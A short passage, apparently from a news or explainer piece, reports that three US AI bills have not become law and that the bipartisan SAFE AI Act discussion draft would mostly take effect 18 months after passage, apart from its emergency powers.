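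None of the three has become law. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one with sponsors from both parties, and only one of them is a Republican. Apart from the emergency powers, most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed.
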